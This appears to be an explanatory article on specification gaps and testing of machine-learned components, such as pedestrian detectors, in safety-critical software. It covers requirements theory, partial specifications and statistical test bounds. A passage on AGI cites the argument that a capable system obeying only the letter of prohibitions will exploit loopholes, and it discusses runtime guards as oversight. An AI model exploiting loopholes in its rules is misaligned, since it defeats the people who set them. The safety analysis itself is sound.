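# Specification gaps and testing of machine-learned components in safety-critical software

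## How safety-critical software is specified and checked

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. It runs flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, radiotherapy machines, train protection and car brakes. Engineers traditionally build it by writing down what each part must do and then checking that the part does it. In conventional software, programmers turn that written description into code, but a learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples. A common example is a pedestrian detector, which takes a camera image and reports whether it shows a person, and where. No engineer has listed what the detector must report for every possible image, and much of what people expect of it isn't written down anywhere. A specification gap is required behaviour that no specification defines. Safety engineers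 have had to work out how to deal with these gaps, because their methods were developed for software with written descriptions.

A system counts as safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, stays below what society tolerates for that use. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. It can be very low. The US National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

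### From hazard analysis to monitoring

Specifying and checking safety-critical software begins with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. An automatic emergency brake, for example, brakes the car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Twenty manufacturers fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian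 as more severe, but a driver can still step on the brake in that case and can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

Engineers use the hazards to derive safeguards, then use the safeguards to derive safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. Each requirement has an integrity level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. Traffic lights might need level 1, and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft might need level 4. ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D, and every requirement derived from a hazard inherits its grade. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable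 level. Developers apply this principle by showing that they followed the prescribed methods of design, review and testing, not by measuring how often the code fails, and many of those methods need a written specification.

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They refine the system's requirements into an architecture and then into the design of single units on the left arm, and write the code at the bottom. They then test the units, the assembled parts and finally the whole system on the right arm, checking each against the description at the same height on the left. So much of the effort goes into the left arm because an error costs far more to fix late than in the requirements phase. Verification checks that a component meets its specification, while validation checks that the system, as specified, serves its purpose safely in the world. An emergency brake whose software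 meets its specification passes verification but still fails validation if the specification left out people pushing bicycles.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a person in a dark coat usually falls under ISO 21448, because the miss results from its training rather than a malfunction.

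Engineers compile the evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It links each hazard to the requirements meant to control it, and each requirement to the reviews and test results that support it. The argument for SMIRK's learned component alone draws on 34 items of documentation and data. SMIRK's operational domain (the conditions it was designed for) is a country road in clear daylight, empty except for at most one pedestrian. After release, engineers monitor a system for anomalies and degradation and document every change they make to it.

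### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" as if they meant the same thing. The software engineer Michael Jackson kept them apart. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the programmed computer the machine and the part of the world it has to affect the environment. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, where the sensors and switches sit. In between come assumptions, E, about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The three have to fit together:

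E, S ⊢ R

The sign stands for entailment. Anyone who grants the assumptions and the specification can deduce the requirement, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The specification is based on two assumptions: that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. It therefore requires the software to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, so that the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches after the motor stops, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops almost four inches too high. Conventional software has a long record of similar failures, in which the code met its specification and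 people were still harmed.

A specification is more restricted than a requirement because it may mention only events that the machine and its environment share. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants no more entries than payments, but the software receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives signals only for a coin and for a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Since visitors cannot enter without pushing the barrier, and cannot push it open when it is locked, the engineers can replace the rule about entries with one about coins, pushes and locks.

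### The emergency brake worked through

Most of an emergency brake yields to the same treatment. US law supplies a requirement to start from. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* obliges most new cars, from September 2029, to brake automatically for a pedestrian at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and to stop short of a test mannequin. (In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator proposed to put the date off to 2031. Current systems, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, do not yet avoid contact consistently at high speed or in low light.) SMIRK has a top speed of 70 km/h, and its makers added the other half of the requirement, that it should brake only for pedestrians. With SMIRK's figures the example looks like this:

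- Requirement: at speeds up to 70 km/h the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path, and the system does not brake for anything else.
- Assumptions: the road is dry; the pedestrian is in plain view of a clean camera, in daylight; the radar measures distance and speed correctly; the brakes act within half a second.
- Specification of the brake controller: whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to collision and the detector reports a pedestrian, signal full braking.
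- Specification of the detector: whenever the image shows a pedestrian, report one, and otherwise report none.

Whether the car can stop in time depends heavily on the assumed road surface. At 70 km/h a car covers 19.4 metres a second, so four seconds' warning of a standing pedestrian gives it 78 metres. The braking distance is v²/2μg, where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction between tyre and road. With μ = 1.02, the value of the dry test surface in the US standard, the car needs 19 metres to brake, plus 10 for the half second before the brakes act. That leaves about 49 metres, or two and a half seconds, so a detector running at ten images a second has about 25 images in which to find the pedestrian. On packed snow, with μ near 0.2, the braking distance alone is 96 metres. The radar, detector and controller can then all meet their specifications and the car still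 hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h.

The US tests also limit visibility. They exclude rain, fog and driving into a low sun, and they take place either in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or in near darkness of 0.2 lux or less, which leaves out dusk and most street lighting. Engineers can write down such limits and debate whether they suit the roads where people will drive the car. The brake controller is not difficult to specify either, since every term in its specification is a signal that it receives or sends.

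Engineers cannot complete this derivation for the pedestrian detector. The word "pedestrian" describes something in the street, but the detector receives only an array of 752 by 480 pixels, and under Jackson and Zave's rule its specification may mention nothing else. In the turnstile example, a mechanism linked the event that the software could not register to one that it could. Nobody has found a law that links a person's presence to a set of pixel values in a form that an engineer could write in place of "pedestrian".

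Borg and colleagues set numerical targets for a pedestrian detector. It must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image. A detector that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images at random would meet the 7% limit but fail this target, because it would miss the pedestrian in two or more of the five images in about 4% of runs. The detector must also find people "irrespective of their appearance". The numerical targets can be tested if someone has marked which images contain pedestrians. They form a partial specification, a checkable statement of some of the required behaviour, but they do not determine what the detector must output for any particular image.

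### What training produces

Since nobody can write the detector's rules, engineers train it. In supervised training, they collect example images and label each with the right answer, in this case a box around every pedestrian. They choose a model, usually a neural network, with very many adjustable parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The network with its final parameters is the component. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training, and the network's error rate on these held-out images is the usual measure of success.

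A specification determines the correct output for every input in a stated range, which may contain infinitely many inputs, so a tester can check any single output against it. A permitted miss rate often stands in for a specification, but it doesn't determine the correct output for any input. If a detector is allowed to miss 7% of pedestrians, any particular miss could be one of those permitted. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, therefore hold that engineers can require correctness of a learned component only as a probability.

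The rate is also an average over the sample. According to the National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to achieve a low overall error. If one in two hundred pedestrians in the sample uses a wheelchair, missing all of them adds at most half a percentage point to a detector's miss rate. If the car is then used near a hospital, where more pedestrians use wheelchairs, the measured rate no longer describes its performance.

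The National Academies describe the training set as a specification, though one that will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki reject this view because nothing guarantees that the examples represent the inputs the component will receive. The disagreement is partly about what "specification" means. On either view, most of the images the detector will receive have no answer agreed in advance.

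### Three kinds of specification gap

Some behaviour goes unspecified because nobody thought to write it down. Borg and colleagues took most of SMIRK's requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection. The requirement that the detector work for people of every size and appearance seems obvious in hindsight, but it was added only during a formal inspection. Such omissions occur in all software, and engineers can find more of them through hazard workshops, inspections and accident reports. They can also narrow what the specification covers. SMIRK's specification excludes people sitting or lying on the road, which makes the limit explicit but does not protect someone who has fallen in front of the car.

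"Irrespective of their appearance" is a different kind of gap. Any reader understands the requirement, but it cannot be written as a condition on 360,960 pixels, so further inspection of the document does not help. Engineers have to convey the meaning through examples, or constrain the output with partial specifications that leave "appearance" undefined. The examples they choose then determine what the word covers. In SMIRK's simulator, it covers eight figures: six adults in casual or business dress, a boy, and a male road worker.

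Training leaves a further gap even when the requirement is clear and the labels are right. Training examples specify the output only for those examples, and many different networks can fit them equally well but give different outputs for other inputs. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The development data for SMIRK's detector contained three of the eight figures, two men and a woman, but no child. The detector's response to a child therefore depends on how the network happened to generalize from its examples, and no document or label specified it. Adding children to the data would narrow the gap but not close it, because nobody can collect an image of every combination of person, posture, light and background. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the network is smooth, meaning that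 an input between two known cases gets an output between their labels. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

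## Arguments about what can be specified

Engineers could close many specification gaps by writing more detailed specifications, provided the missing behaviour can be written down. People who study safety-critical systems disagree about how much of a learned component's behaviour can be. Some think that a category such as "pedestrian" has no usable definition. Others reply that the training data serve as a definition, or that conventional software has never had complete specifications either.

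### Categories without definitions

Spanfelner and colleagues argued that a car has to recognise the categories people use, because it moves around in a human world. Rules capture those categories only in part, so examples have to supply the rest. Salay and Czarnecki adopted this argument. The V-shaped development process does not allow for such gaps, because each step on its left arm refines a description that engineers take to be complete. Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for every legal input, and partial if it allows at least one and sometimes several.

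Salay and Czarnecki partially define a pedestrian using a sufficient condition, which identifies images that certainly show one, and a necessary condition, which rules images out. The sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. It misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone whose head is hidden, and it wrongly includes shop-window mannequins and the test mannequin in the US braking standard. The necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. It excludes lorries and lamp posts but not dogs or dustbins, and it can wrongly exclude a person on stilts. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that both conditions hold with high likelihood, and neither condition determines whether an object under 8 feet tall is a pedestrian if it is not visibly standing on two legs.

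Formal logic does not help. A formula can state that the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected, but "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define over pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. As a partial solution, they suggest that engineers describe the body as a jointed wire frame that a program tries to fit to the image, though models of this type still learn part of their shape from examples.

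Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the requirement. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" needs only lidar or radar and ordinary signal processing, and a system that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to check, before using a learned component, whether ordinary code could meet the safety requirement, and to use code if it could. This substitution suits a slow warehouse vehicle, which can stop for anything, but works much less well for SMIRK, the demonstrator emergency brake, which must not brake for anything except pedestrians. SMIRK's radar already reports obstacles, and its pedestrian detector is there to keep the car from braking for all of them.

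The argument from categories also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. People cannot define a pedestrian, yet they nearly always agree on whether a clear photograph shows one. Salay and Czarnecki remark that every human is an expert on pedestrians, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a detector without a written specification, if the logic were readable. A tester can likewise ask people to label any image. Without a definition, however, engineers cannot make a statement about all images at once. By Salay and Czarnecki's scoring, they therefore lose about half the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262.

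### Whether a training set is a specification

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that the training set can count as the missing specification when examples have to supply what rules leave out. It acknowledges that such a specification is always incomplete.

Salay and Czarnecki base their denial on the role of a specification in a safety argument. A specification covers inputs that nobody has listed, and it gives engineers something independent to check the component against. Training cannot also serve as that check, because it adjusts the network to reproduce the examples as closely as it can.

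*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recounts a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic that shows the danger of treating data as the specification. Researchers who wanted to detect the disease in chest scans used a common set of children's scans as the comparison group, and the resulting classifiers distinguished adults from children. The classifiers fit the data but did not do what the researchers wanted.

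To reach beyond the listed examples, the National Academies rely on the smoothness assumption, that inputs between two examples get outputs between their labels. They leave "between" informal. For a network f, two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, and any λ from 0 to 1, the simplest version would be:

f(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) ≈ λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The smoothness assumption fails when "between" is measured in pixels. Halfway between a picture of a man at 20 metres and a picture of the same man at 40 metres is a double exposure with two transparent men. Engineers have in mind a picture of one man at 30 metres, which is between the other two in distance. For other pairs, they would have to measure along light, clothing or posture. These are all properties of the street, and nobody has defined them in terms of pixels. The assumption also does not help where the labels differ. Between an empty road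 and a fully visible pedestrian are pictures of someone stepping out from behind a van, and smoothness does not determine at which of them the detector must start to report a person.

Networks also break the assumption on inputs close to their training examples. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, cite noise too slight for people to notice that makes image classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on an established benchmark of such attacks. Inputs outside the range of the examples, like the children missing from SMIRK's development data, raise a different problem. The National Academies want the training data to vary in every important way that unfamiliar inputs will, but they concede that nobody can check this before deployment.

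Kuwajima and colleagues at the car-parts maker Denso proposed treating test data as the requirements specification, which developer and customer agree on at the start, and training data as the design specification, which engineers may change until the network does well on the test data. Developers more often collect one body of data and split it, so both parts share the same omissions and nobody knows how well either represents real driving conditions.

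The worked example specifies a test set of 40% fine-day, 30% fine-night, 20% rainy-day and 10% rainy-night images. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night. If pedestrians are distributed across the four conditions in the same proportions as the images, the pedestrian targets average 88%. A network that recognised 95% of pedestrians by day and 77.5% at night would reach the same average but miss the night-time target.

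A test set chosen in this way can show that a component is wrong, which its own training set cannot do. It is still a list of points with smoothness assumed between them. Salay and Czarnecki are therefore right about the training set alone. The National Academies recommend that engineers write down how much data each component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, and that a separate team specify and collect the data for verification. This advice doesn't depend on how the argument is settled.

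### Whether the gap is ordinary

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2020 essay that machine learning is requirements engineering. His textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) develops the comparison. A requirements engineer interviews users, reconciles their conflicting wishes and generalises from them to a specification, much as a training program generalises from data to a model. On this view, the trained model can count as the specification, and turning it into running code is routine. Engineers should therefore ask whether the model fits the problem, which is validation, instead of whether it is correct.

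The textbook contrasts two functions. The first computes the date that follows a given date. A single wrong answer is a bug, and nobody would accept a version that is right for 99% of dates. The second predicts cancer from a scan. Developers might consider 90% accuracy pretty good and would not reject the model for one wrong answer.

Kästner also plays down the contrast with conventional software. In the lecture slides *Model Quality 1*, Kästner calls the thesis a "pet theory" and describes most written specifications as informal and incomplete. Software engineers rarely establish correctness and often settle for "good enough", and the hardest problems lie in interactions with the environment. The Ariane 5 rocket's software worked as specified, but the rocket exploded on launch because the inputs exceeded the specified range.

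The comparison works well for behaviour that somebody forgot to write down, but less well for other behaviour. Even an incomplete requirements document usually lets a reader work out the right output for a given input. People can also read the document and object to it. A customer may notice, for example, that it never mentions wheelchairs. Most trained models are harder for people to judge, as the textbook itself acknowledges, and nobody would find such an omission by reading several million parameters.

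Treating the model as the specification also puts nearly the whole burden on validation, which is the step that fails in aviation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing. They trace the failures to requirements validation, where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

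Verification worked well in aviation because engineers understood how their implementations would behave in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is rarely feasible for learned behaviour. A learned component therefore makes verification less dependable without making validation easier.

### Partial specifications for a pedestrian detector

Whichever side is right, engineers can specify part of what they want. Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification that ISO 26262 expects with the strongest partial specification engineers can find, along with requirements for the data. Except for the limit on pixel changes, the examples below follow or adapt theirs.

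| Kind of statement | Written for the pedestrian detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Report a pedestrian if the image shows a connected, upright body with head, torso, two arms and two legs | Anyone seated, partly hidden or missing a limb |
| Necessary condition | Never report a pedestrian for an object 2.4 metres tall or more | Everything shorter |
| Invariance | Adding snow to the image must not change the answer | Whether the first answer was right |
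| Equivariance | If the image shifts 10 pixels to the right, the box around the pedestrian must shift with it | Whether the box was in the right place |
| Bound | Changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range must not change the answer | Larger changes, such as fog or dusk |
| Context | A pedestrian is within a set distance of the road and not in a shop window | Which objects near the road are people |
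| Distribution | The heights of all reported pedestrians must match the known spread of human heights | Any single answer |
| Data requirement | The test images must include a stated number of wheelchair users, by day and by night | Inputs unlike any in the data |

Testers like invariances because they can check them without labels, by running the detector on an image and on an altered copy. Formally, a change g is an invariance of a detector F if F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is shifting the picture one pixel to the right. Taken literally, this invariance would force the detector to give the same answer for every picture, because if blank columns fill the left edge, nothing of a picture 752 pixels wide remains after 752 shifts. Engineers have to add the condition that the pedestrian stays in view, which again relies on the undefined word "pedestrian".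 Adding snow raises the same problem when there is enough of it to hide a person.

A specification can require that a network's output stay the same when the pixels of an image change by less than a set amount, which avoids having to define the objects the network must recognize. Verification programs can prove that some networks meet such a requirement. The National Academies judged in 2025 that the networks these programs could handle were orders of magnitude smaller than those used for perception. The Academies also pointed out that changes in the weather, which matter more than malicious attacks in most applications, often cannot be described as simple changes to an image.

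The height limit is cruder, but a program can check it once the radar supplies the distance. An object's height is roughly its height in pixels times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 80 pixels tall at 40 metres encloses something about 3.2 metres tall, so the program can reject a pedestrian detection there. Salay and Czarnecki also use the rule as a fallback. The system treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian when the learned detector has low confidence, but not all the time, because the car would then brake for dustbins.

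Engineers have the least guidance on data requirements. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 computer vision risks as a possible checklist, though there are soon more combinations than anyone can collect data for. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues propose deriving the requirements from a causal model of the domain, an approach they tried on an industrial fault detector. Requirements researchers still lacked a systematic process for learned systems in August 2026, according to *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026).

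### Systems without a fixed job

Unlike a pedestrian detector, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the whole range of human intellectual work, would have no fixed job. In his forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, asks what engineers could specify for such a system.

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flies through the Sun's corona. They began each project by establishing exactly what the device had to do in every situation that mattered. A sensor, for example, had to deliver a measurement at a fixed interval, with noise and drift below stated limits. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had urged AI researchers to do the same and write hundreds of pages on required behaviours and acceptable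 errors. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for an AGI that founds and runs a company, because people would want such an AGI for its ability to do things that nobody had thought of. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because the idea did not exist.

He still regards these practices as the bare minimum, because an AGI would have to behave well the first time it met conditions that no safe test can reproduce. He admits that he does not know how to apply them, and suspects that the specification would have to describe the system's motives rather than its actions.

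Several commenters answered that a specification need not be complete. One, drawing on Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, suggested specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they can occur. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, its designers have to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another commenter pointed to the law, which already sets out much of what a company founder may not do and relies on courts to settle what it leaves open.

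Byrnes had anticipated this reply, arguing that a capable system that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system obeys the spirit, the list could just say "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys the spirit. This argument is weaker for a component with a fixed job, such as a pedestrian detector. The height limit on pedestrians leaves nearly everything else unspecified, but it is still useful because the detector does not plan ways around it.

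The commenters also discussed the guides to behaviour that AI laboratories write for their models. One described much of the safety work on current chatbots as writing a giant specification covering many situations, such as requests for a bioweapon or for medical advice, and said it gets longer as the models become more capable. Another thought that current models are relatively easy to align in this way. Byrnes considers the work a waste of time as preparation for AGI. An engineer from human spaceflight wondered whether specifying the training data would be more useful. The engineer also wondered whether Anthropic's updated constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, was a step towards specifying motives.

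By the standards of safety-critical software, these guides consist mostly of requirements, with some partial specifications. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Such a document does not determine the output for every request, and "medical advice" is about as hard to define in terms of text strings as "pedestrian" is in terms of pixels. Developers can still test a model against the guide one request at a time, much as they test a detector on labelled images. If the guide has to grow with each generation of models, that is good evidence that earlier versions were incomplete.

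One commenter wanted engineers to aim for something narrower, such as a 99.99% success rate on a limited task. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail in cold rain. They disagree about whether engineers can keep a system within the conditions they have tested. The makers of an emergency brake can restrict its operational domain, at least in theory, but the AGI Byrnes has in mind would have no such limits.

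Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar difficulty but put more trust in the surrounding system. For learned components in general, they find the difficulty in two of their eight steps, the specification of how the system works and its verification. For a general-purpose model, the earlier steps are difficult too, because its developer does not know where people will use it and so cannot list the hazards, which leaves that task to whoever builds the application. If engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture has to compensate, for example with a separate component, called a guard, that checks it while it runs. The AI companies' safety frameworks that they examined rely instead on adjustments to the model, an approach they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

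A guard needs a specification of its own. Engineers can easily specify a guard that blocks braking when the radar reports no object, which would prevent some ghost braking. But a guard against missed pedestrians would have to recognise pedestrians itself or brake for every obstacle.

### Drafting and proving specifications with AI

Language models can propose specifications based on the regulations and accident reports from which engineers draw requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that turn such documents into tests. TARGET translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and generates driving scenarios from it. SAFE extracts the participants, movements and conditions from crash reports and road sketches, then recreates the crash in simulation. Zheng and colleagues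 want engineers to treat a language model's draft as a hypothesis and use other tools to check that it is well formed and consistent, traces back to a requirement, and agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

Those checks are more likely to catch a draft that contradicts itself than one that leaves something out. A specification that never mentions wheelchair users can still be consistent and traceable. Language models should nevertheless help most with omissions, because they can read far more accident reports than the people in a hazard workshop. SMIRK's developers added a requirement on size and appearance only at an inspection, and a drafting tool might have proposed it sooner. This benefit is an expectation, because Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda and did not measure how often models find omissions. Using a model to draft requirements does not solve the grounding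 problem, because the word "pedestrians" in "yield to pedestrians" is undefined whether a model or a person writes it.

Proof has the same limit. Kästner's textbook describes formal verification as expensive and rare outside a few critical pieces of software, such as operating systems and spacecraft control. AI has since made machine-checked proof much cheaper, but engineers still need a statement to prove. They can state that the brake controller must signal full braking whenever the radar and the detector give the agreed signals. They can also write such statements for some learned components, and Zheng and colleagues cite work in which researchers combined a learned controller for emergency braking with a model of the vehicle and verified its safety. But nobody has a comparable statement of the requirement that a detector report every pedestrian.

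Zheng and colleagues therefore advise engineers to prove properties where they can state them, and to draw an explicit boundary after perception. The detector should pass on a description of each object that includes its position, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable. Proofs can start from that description. In Jackson's scheme, E, S ⊢ R, the detector's reliability becomes one of the assumptions E, and the evidence for it must come from tests.

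A proof also shows only that software meets a stated requirement, and that requirement may be wrong. In *spec bugs*, a presentation from the testing company Foretellix, Hollander (2025) uses the term for stated requirements that fail "to capture what we actually want", and calls them perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. Foretellix has a commercial interest in the subject, but Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents supports this concern. Making proofs easier to produce strengthens verification, but the aircraft failures they describe came from validation.

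Attempting a proof can still expose some missing assumptions. If an engineer tries to deduce the emergency brake's requirement from its specifications without assuming anything about the road surface, the deduction fails, and a verification program can return a counterexample in which a car on packed snow stops too late. The program will not return a counterexample involving a pedestrian in a wheelchair unless someone has included wheelchairs in the model of the street.

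## How much a test campaign can prove

Nobody can prove that a detector reports every pedestrian, so engineers have to test it on a sample of encounters and estimate how often it fails. Even a test with no failures supports only a limited claim about the failure rate. The limit comes from a short calculation that is the same for trained networks and hand-written programs.

### The bound for a test without failures

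Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The component passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all of n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the failure rate at which n passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After 3/p tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6/p such tests.

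A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs a longer campaign. The probability of at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who stops after 3/p tests if they all pass, but continues to 4.7/p after one failure, will accept a component exactly at the limit in 7.6% of campaigns instead of 5%.

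The 95% describes the procedure, which passes a component exactly at the limit in one campaign out of twenty. It is not the probability that this particular component is good enough. The procedure also often rejects components that meet the limit. A component that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing 3/p tests in a row, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

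To show that a pedestrian detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, its developers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which is a large but possible campaign. The result covers only the mix of encounters in the sample. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, the sample contains about 150 wheelchair users, and 150 encounters without a miss support a limit of only one miss in 50. To make the original claim for wheelchair users, the developers need 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users. Each other scenario with its own claim, such as children at dusk, requires another 30,000, so twenty such scenarios take 600,000 encounters.

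Aviation's target is far stricter, at no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour for transport aircraft (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). Showing this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Airlines make roughly forty million flights a year, so if a flight averages two hours, the whole industry would need nearly forty years to fly that many hours.

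The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year life, and that an aircraft carries many critical systems.

### Three classic calculations

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued against relying on testing alone. They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated that a tester would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

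Developers who fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement can still face a very long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. They also rejected running several separately written versions and multiplying their failure rates, because experiments had found that such versions tend to fail together.

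Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe after watching software run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free observation. During the debugging of a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the average time that testers could claim the system would run before its next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair takes more testing and brings less improvement.

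In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of showing with the same confidence that they were safer.

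Safety is hard to demonstrate from deaths because they are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. A larger fleet would also shorten the test, and by the same arithmetic 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. But a company with 2,500 cars on public roads has already released its product, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could show before release.

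Standards and regulators have handled the gap in different ways. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to meet the overall target with separate protection systems. That failure rate is the same as in the pedestrian example, and 30,000 realistic demands can support it.

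Many later writers treated figures like this as a general limit on software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed such a limit. What an assessor can claim depends on the system and on the evidence that people can practically collect.

### Assumptions behind the bound

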